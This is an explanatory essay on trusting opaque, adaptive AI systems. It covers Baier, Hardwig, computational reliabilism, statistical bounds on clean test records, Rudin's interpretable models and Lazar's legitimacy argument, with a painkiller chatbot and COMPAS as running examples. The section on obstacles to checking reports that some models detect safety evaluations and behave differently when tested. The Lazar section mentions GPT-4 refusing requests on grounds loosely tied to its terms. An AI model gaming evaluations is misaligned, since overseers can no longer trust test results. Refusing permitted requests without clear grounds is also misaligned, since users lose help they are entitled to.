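# Trust in opaque adaptive AI systems that users cannot verify, and what follows for regulation

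## What it means to trust a system you cannot check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice and make decisions that the people affected cannot check. A model scores a loan application or a medical scan, and the borrower or patient sees the result but not how the model reached it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what, if anything, makes it reasonable to act on such results, and about what governments should require of the systems' makers. Part of the difficulty is opacity, which means that a person cannot find out or follow how a system reached its output. The rest is that many of these systems are adaptive, so their behaviour changes after release through learning, updates by the maker, or stored information about the user.

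Suppose a woman on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with it. The chatbot says a single dose is fine, and she takes one. To check that answer herself, she would need enough pharmacology to judge the evidence and the time to read it. To check the system, she would need access to the model, or at least a record of how often it gets such questions wrong. If she means to ask again next month, she would also need some assurance that the system will not have changed. She has none of these things. She could phone a pharmacist, and on a question like this she should, but that replaces the chatbot rather than checking it, and if she phoned every time she would not need the chatbot.

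### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Taking the pill is reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. She may have been completely confident, or merely resigned because the pharmacy had closed. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes reliance from trust with the example of shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned goods at the local shop. They may have nowhere else to buy food, so they anxiously keep buying it there and count on the new security guards to scare poisoners off. They still rely on the shop's food, though they no longer trust the people around them.

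On Baier's account, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on other people's good will. She describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, by contrast, merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his concern for them.

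If trust requires good will from the trusted party, the patient cannot trust a chatbot unless chatbots have good will to offer. She relies on it roughly as the neighbours relied on Kant. Writers on AI often use a looser definition. In *Trust, Regulation and Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence within the European Region*, Middleton, Letouzé and colleagues adopt the management scholar Denise Rousseau's definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Since expectations about behaviour are enough, this definition can apply to machines. In this looser sense, trust is willing reliance without checking, which leaves the person exposed if the system or those behind it fail.

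Baier's point about betrayal still applies to the people behind the chatbot. A firm that knew its chatbot got drug questions wrong, and sold it as a health adviser anyway, has betrayed its customers rather than merely disappointed them. Baier also treats trust as a relation with three places (A trusts B with some valued thing C). The patient trusts the chatbot with her health on one narrow point. She may also trust its maker with the information that she takes a blood thinner, and good grounds for one kind of trust don't justify the other.

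Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, or of the people behind it, that make trust in it well placed. It differs from trust because people can trust a system that lacks these qualities, or distrust one that has them. Baier's later lecture *Trust* describes trust as including a belief in both the goodwill and the competence of the trusted, and research on attitudes to machines has found a similar split. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words about trust and found that the words fell into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood's example is a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without fail, but takes no account of civilians nearby. Despite its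 excellent performance, a peacekeeping force would be right not to want it, while an army fighting another army might find it highly trustworthy. It therefore makes little sense to ask for an overall grade of trustworthiness before specifying what the system is for.

### Deferring to someone you cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people should sometimes believe what they cannot check, and that a layperson who insists on checking will often end up less rational. Hardwig was writing about human experts, but most later discussions of deference to AI take up some version of the argument.

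In Hardwig's argument, an expert, A, has done the inquiry needed to find out whether some claim is true. A layperson, B, has not and could not, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B's reasons are evidence that A knows what A is talking about, but they are not evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer, for example, gets no stronger when B finds out that oncologists have studied it. Hardwig holds that such reasons are enough to make B's belief rational, and argues that denying this has an absurd consequence. In any complex society, far more is known than one person could verify, so if second-hand reasons did not count, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

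Experts are in the same position with one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data alone. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Asking around does not restore independence, because a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist must then defer to those doctors too.

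Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who may have a stake in the outcome, may be lying, or may be covering for colleagues. These suspicions are stronger grounds for a layperson than for a colleague, because colleagues can test the argument directly and will catch a biased one. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis.

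Less of this carries over to the chatbot than one might hope. Hardwig says that a sound chain of deference must end with someone who possesses the evidence. For the patient's answer, there may be no such person. The pharmacologists whose papers went into the training data had evidence about the drugs, but none of them endorsed this answer. The engineers have test results about the system but may know nothing about the drugs. The patient could still have good reason to believe that the system usually gets such questions right. That would be justification by track record, which doesn't require anyone to have investigated her question.

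She also loses most of the cues that help people judge a human adviser. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that AI systems lack "epistemic failure markers": they show no hesitation or self-doubt and give no access to their reasoning, so users find it harder to notice errors. This fits a scan classifier better than a chatbot, which can produce hedges and reasons on request. But the patient cannot tell whether those reasons had anything to do with how the system produced its answer. Some failures are also unlike those of a human expert, and nobody would think to look for them in a doctor. For example, Lange cites a 2023 finding that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options.

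A second opinion from another chatbot is also a weaker check than one from another doctor, who may have trained in a different place and seen different patients. Two chatbots may have learned from much the same text, so when they agree, they could both be making the same mistake. Middleton and colleagues list the independence of models trained on common data among the unsolved problems of AI assurance.

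Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with an established advantage over them, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not consider. The last exception is a real improvement on plain deference. If the patient has a stomach ulcer and did not tell the system, she should not let its answer override that fact. The other exceptions are harder for her to use, because she would need to know where the system has been validated and how it tends to fail, which she did not know at the start.

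### What stands in the way of checking

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that can prevent people from inspecting a system. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

When a system is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that COMPAS is a statistical model that a trained reviewer could assess if given access, which only a trade-secret claim prevents. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep using the scores, but required written warnings and forbade them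 to treat a score as decisive. A law requiring disclosure or audit access would have made verification possible.

Disclosing how a system works does not give users the skill to check it. A defendant who cannot read a statistical model does not benefit from having a copy, though a defence expert might. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience for what its owners reveal. Disclosure therefore helps unskilled users only through other people, whom someone has to train and pay.

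Scale and complexity are worse obstacles to checking. A large neural network produces its output using a vast quantity of numbers set in training, and few if any of them mean anything on their own. Some makers publish all of these numbers, but downloading them would bring the patient no closer to knowing about her painkiller.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, described the strongest form of this opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. Study may remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, which Humphreys thought most processes in computational science have because the computations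 are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. In an example he takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg, a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

The definition concerns knowing *all* the relevant elements, and a person can often get by on fewer. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of opaque methods without examining how they work, as long as other methods provide independent checks on the results. The patient with her phone lacks the other methods that astronomers often have. Disclosure can also help without removing the opacity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as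 a Principal-Agent Problem*, observe that the owner of even an inscrutable model can reveal what the model was meant to achieve, what data went into it, and how its errors are distributed across groups of people. They add that the degree of inscrutability is partly the decision-maker's own choice, since a more explainable model often performs nearly as well. This weakens the excuse that nobody could understand the model, at least for systems that score and classify.

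Rost adds an obstacle that Burrell's scheme does not cover. Some of the most capable recent models can detect safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy, and they behave differently when they do. Even an evaluator with full access to such a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and training logs may be unable to tell what it will do in ordinary use. Disclosure does not solve this problem if the model changes its behaviour when it detects a test. Rost offers this typology as a hypothesis based on six cases that a single analyst rated, but the point about evaluations does not depend on those ratings.

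### Four ways behaviour changes

Even if a patient could establish that today's chatbot is trustworthy, she would still have to consider whether next month's will be. Its answers could change or get worse in four ways, and a promise that covers one may be useless against another.

The system might keep learning in use, so that the cases it processes change the model itself. Middleton and colleagues distinguish systems that stop learning before deployment from those that makers allow to adapt during deployment, and warn that a unit's behaviour can drift from the factory model after release. Much AI does not learn in use, although people often imagine that all of it does. The United States Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, and most current ones, according to Rost, use fixed algorithms. Chatbots also mostly run on weights that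 do not change between releases. A conversation may become training data for a later version, but it does not usually change the current one.

For a chatbot, the more common cause of change is an update by its maker. The company retrains or replaces the model, often under the same product name, and the same question then gets a different answer. Update opacity is the user's inability to explain why the answer changed.

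Storing information about a user changes the model's input but not the model. If the patient mentioned kidney trouble in March and the system stored that, it includes that with her question in June. Her sister can type the same question and get a different answer. This may well be an improvement (pharmacists keep records for the same reason), but a tester who starts with an empty account sees neither sister's answer.

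A model can also become less reliable without changing, because the world around it changes. If new research shows that a painkiller is riskier than doctors had thought, an answer that was reasonable when the model was released becomes a bad one. Such a system is not, strictly speaking, adaptive. But a promise never to change the model would be the wrong one to ask for, because that promise would rule out correcting the answer.

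Wood uses "adaptation" in a somewhat different sense. Following Pei Wang, Wood defines AI by its capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and concludes that such systems will rarely be wholly predictable. That may be right, but a system can also be unpredictable without changing. A fixed classifier can handle a scan unlike any in its training data, and freezing the software would not make its response more predictable, because the unpredictability was already present at release.

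### Why experience and choice give little protection

People buy many things they do not understand. Few drivers could explain how a gearbox works, but they notice when one fails, and they tell their friends. Markets can discipline sellers this way when buyers can judge a product's quality by using it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni drew attention to credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

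Cofone and Strandburg argue that AI decision systems are in many ways credence goods. Advice can be one too. The patient who takes the painkiller and feels fine learns very little about whether the advice was good, because a dangerous combination can still do no harm on most occasions. An employer that buys software to screen job applications is hardly better placed, since it sees how the people it hired turn out but never sees the ones it turned away. Amazon tested a screening tool it had developed and discovered that it put women at a disadvantage, but no applicant could have run that test.

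Users can check some of what an AI system produces. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, can usually see whether the column adds up. The term fits best where errors are rare, delayed or spread thinly over many people, because sellers then have little to gain from quality that buyers cannot see. Cofone and Strandburg count nutrition labels, professional licensing and the approval of drugs before sale among society's existing answers to that kind of market failure. These measures are very different, and economics alone is not enough to choose between them for AI.

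Often the person who bears the risk is not the buyer. The patient could close the chatbot, but a job applicant who objects to screening software can avoid it only by giving up the chance at the job. A borrower can try another bank, but that bank may use a similar model. A defendant cannot choose a different court. According to Rost, defendants scored by COMPAS can neither inspect the algorithm nor contest its inputs, and they can challenge its use only through ordinary appeal. Like Baier's shoppers, these people rely on the system because they have to, so the number of people a system processes does not measure how many trust it.

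United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* goes further, arguing that a flawed human judgment can be questioned and appealed, whereas a biased algorithm that handles millions of decisions a day makes conventional contestation "largely illusory". That is often about right for one person contesting one score, but it is too pessimistic about institutions. Rost records that several American jurisdictions have restricted, modified or withdrawn risk-assessment tools after criticism, and *Loomis* itself limited what judges may do with a score. These changes took courts and governments, though, and were not an option for defendants already sentenced.

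### Where the views divide

People can accept all of this and still disagree about the patient. Some think that a good enough record of correct answers, measured under conditions like hers, is all the justification she needs. Others think that anyone subject to a consequential decision is owed reasons they can follow, however good the record. People also disagree about what she is trusting. Perhaps a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust, and the proper objects are the companies, professions and regulators that answer for it. Whichever view is right, it must address how much last year's test can show about this year's version, or about the same version after conditions have changed. The political dispute depends on all of these questions. If users cannot check a system and often cannot opt out of it, should the state let companies release it and make them pay for any harm, or should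 it require some kind of proof beforehand, and if so, what should companies have to prove?

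## The view that tested reliability is enough

Suppose pharmacists had checked the answers the patient's chatbot gave to 3,000 questions about painkillers and blood thinners, and had found no mistakes. Some philosophers would say that this record gives her all the justification she needs to believe the next answer, even though neither she nor the pharmacists could explain how the chatbot reaches its answers.

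The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) worked out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. In Goldman's own example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup and is still there tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. People can benefit from the machine's reliability without looking inside it. Durán and Formanek accept Humphreys' point that people cannot follow most scientific computations, and they look for evidence of reliability outside the computation.

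Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medicine and added an argument against relying on explanations instead. Software that explains a black box, for instance by drawing a heatmap over the parts of a scan that mattered most, is itself a program that the doctor cannot follow, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it too. Testing the explaining software could provide that reason, but trust would then rest on testing, and one might as well test the original system. This is a good argument against explanations supplied by a second program, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a checklist that adds up points.

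### The indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable, and put most weight on verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation means comparing its results with real-world measurements. Validating a system that forecasts the course of a disease could mean comparing its forecasts with the records of earlier patients.

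Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other whole regional populations, predicted nearly the same peak time, which is a reason to believe that prediction. Their estimates of how many people the epidemic would affect differed by 5 to 10 percent, because the regional model assumed that people mix evenly.

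A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is also evidence of reliability, since programmers tend to keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed. A famous failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The last source of evidence is expert knowledge, since experts choose a model's assumptions and know roughly what range its results should fall in. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself, though it carries more weight in climate science because data for validation are scarce.

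In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the list to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, and how the builders collected data and tested the system. Scientific practice covers whether the system incorporates sound concepts and theories from its field. The third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, covers the debates, replications and trials through which a community accepts or rejects a system. On this account, good performance is necessary but not sufficient.

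Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody should believe its classifications anyway, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had learned only from faces.

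Someone who cares only about testing can reach the same conclusion more directly. Wu and Zhang showed that the network could tell two collections of photographs apart, but that falls far short of showing that it can tell whether a stranger has committed a crime. A trial on new people from other places might well have shown that it can't, and Durán also wonders whether the score would hold on a larger and more varied set. But choosing the right further trial takes some knowledge of crime and of photographs. So the scientific and social indicators are useful even to someone who relies only on testing, because they suggest where a good score might be misleading.

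Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to critics that the list was never fixed and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. That is reasonable in science, where people can go on arguing. But a regulator eventually has to say yes or no, and an unweighted list provides no rule for when to say which.

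### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a plainer version of the view by pointing to how medicine already works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and were still uncertain why it works. Doctors also judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, often without being able to say exactly how they reached that judgment.

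Treatments based on plausible explanations have done much harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often than those who did not. London concludes that careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation when knowledge of causes is patchy. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit, "simply a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

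The hardest case for London is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how asthma affected its predictions. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care and would have been wrong only as a guide to who needs care. London concludes that hospitals should test a system for the exact decision they plan to use it for, and use it for nothing else.

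That rule is right, but it is harder to follow than it looks. A test on past hospital records would have scored the network's asthma predictions as correct, because the asthma patients in those records did survive. To catch the problem by testing alone, someone would have had to let the network guide admissions and then count the deaths. It was much easier and safer to notice that the model treated asthma as protective and ask why.

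The comparison with drugs is therefore weaker than it might seem. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random and measure what happens to them, while many tests of AI systems only compare outputs with stored answers. A high score on such a test does not provide the same evidence as a century of aspirin use. London does ask for the more demanding test, a trial that compares the system with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients.

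In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) similarly argue that regulation should centre on validation, because explanations are often unreliable and can make people trust bad recommendations. They classify systems by validity and explainability. A system that people can understand but that has not passed its tests belongs only in supervised trials, whereas a valid but opaque system may be suitable for high-stakes work if there are audits and liability for harm. They say developers should still invest in explanation where it is affordable. Their claim that validation is often cheaper than explanation is plausible for large neural networks, but they give no cost figures for either.

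### What a clean record proves

How much would the patient learn from those 3,000 correct answers? Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one question, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

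(The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.) With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At that failure rate, the chatbot would give about 1,000 wrong answers to a million such questions. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 0.1 percent. A single mistake among the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take three million clean trials.

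The bound depends on the questions being independent. Suppose the 3,000 questions covered only 300 combinations of drugs, each worded in ten ways, and the chatbot got each combination either right in all ten wordings or wrong in all ten. The pharmacists would then have run only 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 percent.

The bound also holds only if future cases resemble the trials, as they would if the testers had drawn their questions at random from those that patients will go on to ask. An example from cosmology shows how badly this can go wrong. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 percent. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation. A million more trials on the first simulation would have tightened the bound and revealed nothing about the second. Doboszewski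 and Elder would trust an opaque method in territory that other methods have already explored, provided that its users have benchmarked it there, trained it on varied data and kept track of possible biases. Beyond that territory, they would also want independent methods to agree with it. (An update to the chatbot, or a change in the world, raises the same problem over time.)

### Which cases count

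The philosophers Conee and Feldman describe a general form of this worry in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. They point out that anyone who says a belief is justified because a reliable process produced it must say clearly what the process is. The process behind the patient's answer can be described as "asking the chatbot", "asking it about drug interactions", or "asking it about this painkiller, on a blood thinner, with a stomach ulcer". Each description covers a different group of cases, and each group may have a different failure rate.

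Measuring reliability over a very broad group of cases is useless. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested an image-recognition model on vehicles in unusual positions. It recognised a school bus in normal poses but took an overturned one for a snowplough, and it got 97 percent of the possible poses wrong. Hardly anyone would conclude that the model is unreliable on an ordinary road, where buses are nearly always upright. Groups can also be too narrow. James Beebe proposed sorting cases by every factor that affects accuracy, a statistical solution that Dutant and Olsson examine in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* Taken far enough, this sorting can leave groups in which the system is always right or always wrong, and then calling it reliable for a case means only that it got the case right.

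If only 30 of the 3,000 questions involved someone with an ulcer, then only 30 error-free trials apply to people like the patient, and the 3/n rule raises the bound on the error rate from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. This evidence is more relevant to her but much weaker. The other 2,970 trials would also count as evidence for her if ulcers made no difference to the chatbot's accuracy, but they may well make a difference.

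I don't think this refutes the view, because everyone who uses statistics has the same problem, including doctors whose patients differ from the people in a drug trial. A workable answer is to count cases that are similar to the present one in features that people have reason to think affect accuracy, and to state which features those are. Location may be one of them, since Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. But choosing the group requires judgment about medicine and about the system, not just a test result.

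### How the patient could know

On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer doesn't know that the process behind it is reliable. This has an odd result if two patients download health apps at random and one gets an excellent app while the other gets a worthless one. Only the first would be justified in believing her app, though neither patient could tell the two apps apart.

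Durán and Formanek recognize the gap and partly close it. They allow a researcher to rely on a simulation without following its steps, but anyone who considers a particular checking method reliable must be able to say why. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) lists the transmission of warrant among three major challenges to the view. Good methods and skilled people can still produce a bad system, so their merits do not automatically pass to its outputs.

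For the patient, I think the chain can end with the pharmacists who marked the test. They have evidence that the chatbot usually gets such questions right, even if nobody has the evidence that Hardwig asked for about this particular answer. If she has good reason to trust them and knows which version they tested, she has a respectable second-hand reason to believe the answer. Without some such report, she is in the same position as the person with the randomly chosen app.

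Scientists can often also check an opaque system's outputs themselves. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project in which 11,482 volunteers found asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images, and an opaque classifier trained on their work then searched the whole archive. It found 2,487 new trails, and the scientists who reviewed them confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third of the classifier's finds were left unconfirmed, so the classifier deserved trust only in combination with the scientists' review.

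### From an average to one person

A failure rate describes a group, but a patient wants to know her own risk. To some extent this is true of all medicine, since doctors prescribe based on average results from trials. If the group is well chosen and she knows of nothing else that sets her apart from it, its failure rate is the best estimate of her own risk. Systems can also give an uncertainty estimate with each output. Durán and Jongsma accept this as a possible further indicator, though someone would have to test whether the estimates match the actual errors.

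A more serious difficulty is that a failure rate counts all errors alike. Humphreys argues that some errors are so bad that a single one is a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses NarxCare, software that wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán replies that such errors reveal that an indicator of reliability was missing, incorrect or unsuited to the conditions of use. Running the system again can help show whether an error was a random glitch, which need not count against the system, or a systematic fault, which needs a remedy.

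This advice is useful to engineers, but it comes too late to help the woman. A better reply is to set a separate, much lower limit for dangerous errors instead of counting all errors alike. By the 3/n rule, however, lower limits take more trials to establish.

Even a well-founded probability does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the warning and put safety first, so Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. A defendant facing a risk score might go further and say that a court owes him reasons about his own case, however accurate testing shows the score to be.

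### Standards and trials

If tested reliability is enough, regulators can focus on what a model does rather than how it works inside. They would require the maker to state the task and the people the system is for. They would also set a maximum rate for each kind of error and require a trial large enough to show that the system stays below it. London would limit medical systems to the tasks for which they have passed such tests. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel add independent testing bodies, validation both before and after release, and public datasets and computing power so that small firms can afford the work.

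Marking a chatbot's test answers takes far more work than asking the questions. Showing that it gives dangerous advice no more than once in 10,000 answers would take 30,000 answers without any dangerous advice, and somebody competent would have to check each one. For a rare disease, there may be too few patients to run the trial. But the standard could be the reliability of whatever people would otherwise use, rather than near-perfection. If pharmacists on the phone got one such question in 200 wrong, about 600 representative questions answered without error would be enough to show, at the 95 percent level, that the chatbot was wrong no more often than they were.

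## The view that people are owed reasons

Some critics of opaque systems think a defendant who gets a high risk score is entitled to know why. Test results would not give him the reason, even if they came from a clean trial like one on 600 questions that lets a patient see how often a chatbot goes wrong. The critics make two separate arguments. The first, about error, is that people who can read a model will catch mistakes that testing misses. The second, about authority, is that courts, banks and platforms owe reasons to the people under their power even when every output is correct. A good test record partly answers the argument about error but does little to answer the one about authority.

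### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) bases her argument on error. She asks developers to build models that people can follow from the start. Developers might, for example, allow only a handful of factors, or require that the predicted risk never falls as the number of past crimes rises. The usual alternative is to build a black box and then a second model to explain it. Rudin points out that the second model cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary, and that a second model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten.

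A simple model can closely match a black box's outputs and still mislead people about how the black box works. When the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, it relied on a simple model of the COMPAS scores that included race as a factor. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Durán and Jongsma would test the black box directly instead of building a simple model of it, while Rudin would get rid of the black box.

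Rudin's main exhibit is a set of three rules that can replace COMPAS. The rules predict that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three priors. For everyone else they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A person might have written them on a napkin, but they came from an algorithm that searches for the list with the lowest value of

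share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule added to the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A readable model has benefits that an accuracy score does not measure. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). If a short model uses a defendant's age and priors, he can check them himself. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is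 missing.

A model trained on data would have been a tougher rival than COMPAS, which experts designed by hand. But Rudin reports that standard machine learning also does no better than simple models at predicting reoffending, and that the same was true in a 2018 credit-scoring contest. An interpretable model won a prize in that contest, even though the organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin argues that a limited set of data usually allows many different models that fit about equally well, and that if this collection of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory, which gives a reason to look for a simple model but does not prove that one exists.

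Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder law looks easier to enforce because the seller has to build the interpretable models. Under the stricter law, someone else may have to build one first, and Rudin admits that there is little money in selling a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

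Some of this applies even to the patient with the painkiller. A three-rule model could not hold a conversation with her, but her question has a short answer that a pharmacist could look up in a table of drug interactions. If a chatbot consulted such a table and displayed the entry, she could show it to a pharmacist.

### Why accurate power still needs reasons

The philosopher Seth Lazar would object to courts using COMPAS in secret even if it never made a mistake. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) starts from power, which one party has over others when it can shape their prospects, options and beliefs and they cannot do the same in return. Those who set and enforce an institution's rules use power to govern. They need good ends, but they must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide in the first place. Accurate outputs bear only on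 the ends, and even a dictator who rules wisely and kindly lacks the right to decide.

Lazar adds that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them meet these conditions. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables using a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The town did appoint this constable, but nobody can establish that, so Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by any reason to obey. The example shows only that people need to know who has authority. Lazar argues that they also need to know how decisions are made, because officials must follow rules of fair procedure, such as treating like cases alike and using only proper evidence. Nobody can hold officials to those rules without some way of finding out whether they followed them.

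On Lazar's account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person whose case it is. Most writers on the subject put the individual first. An institution therefore need not send reasons with every decision, as long as it can supply them when asked, and it can often explain the whole system rather than one result. The explanation has to enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the power is legitimate. This requires saying which rules the system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who approved it, but not how a neural network works internally. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. Litigation revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and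 people could see this problem without understanding machine learning.

This is easier to satisfy than a demand to explain every output. But Lazar says that a person who gets the right decision by an improper route will often have no valid complaint of his own, although the public does. That is awkward for the defendant, who may need reasons to find out whether the decision was right. Lazar also counts a chance to see the evidence and mount a defence as part of fair procedure, and that seems a better basis for the defendant's claim to reasons than the public's interest.

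London argues from medicine that people can sensibly prefer a treatment that works even if nobody knows how it works. This does not trouble Lazar much, because trials can measure whether a treatment works and a good doctor wants what the patient wants, while neither condition reliably holds for bail decisions. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. The court can count rearrests among the people it releases, but those are the people it thought safer. Lazar largely leaves the medical case to those who focus on testing, because a chatbot that advises a patient about painkillers is not governing her. A chatbot that refuses to discuss painkillers is closer to governing her, and Lazar does count such refusals as governance. In Lazar's example, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused requests on grounds that users could connect only loosely to the company's published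 terms.

### Performing well and being accepted as rightful

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri asks instead whether people accept power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. A system can perform well, meaning that it is safe and accurate and pursues the right aims, and still lack legitimacy. Abiri's example is social media, which let far more people speak to large audiences and still provoked a long fight over why a handful of companies should set the rules.

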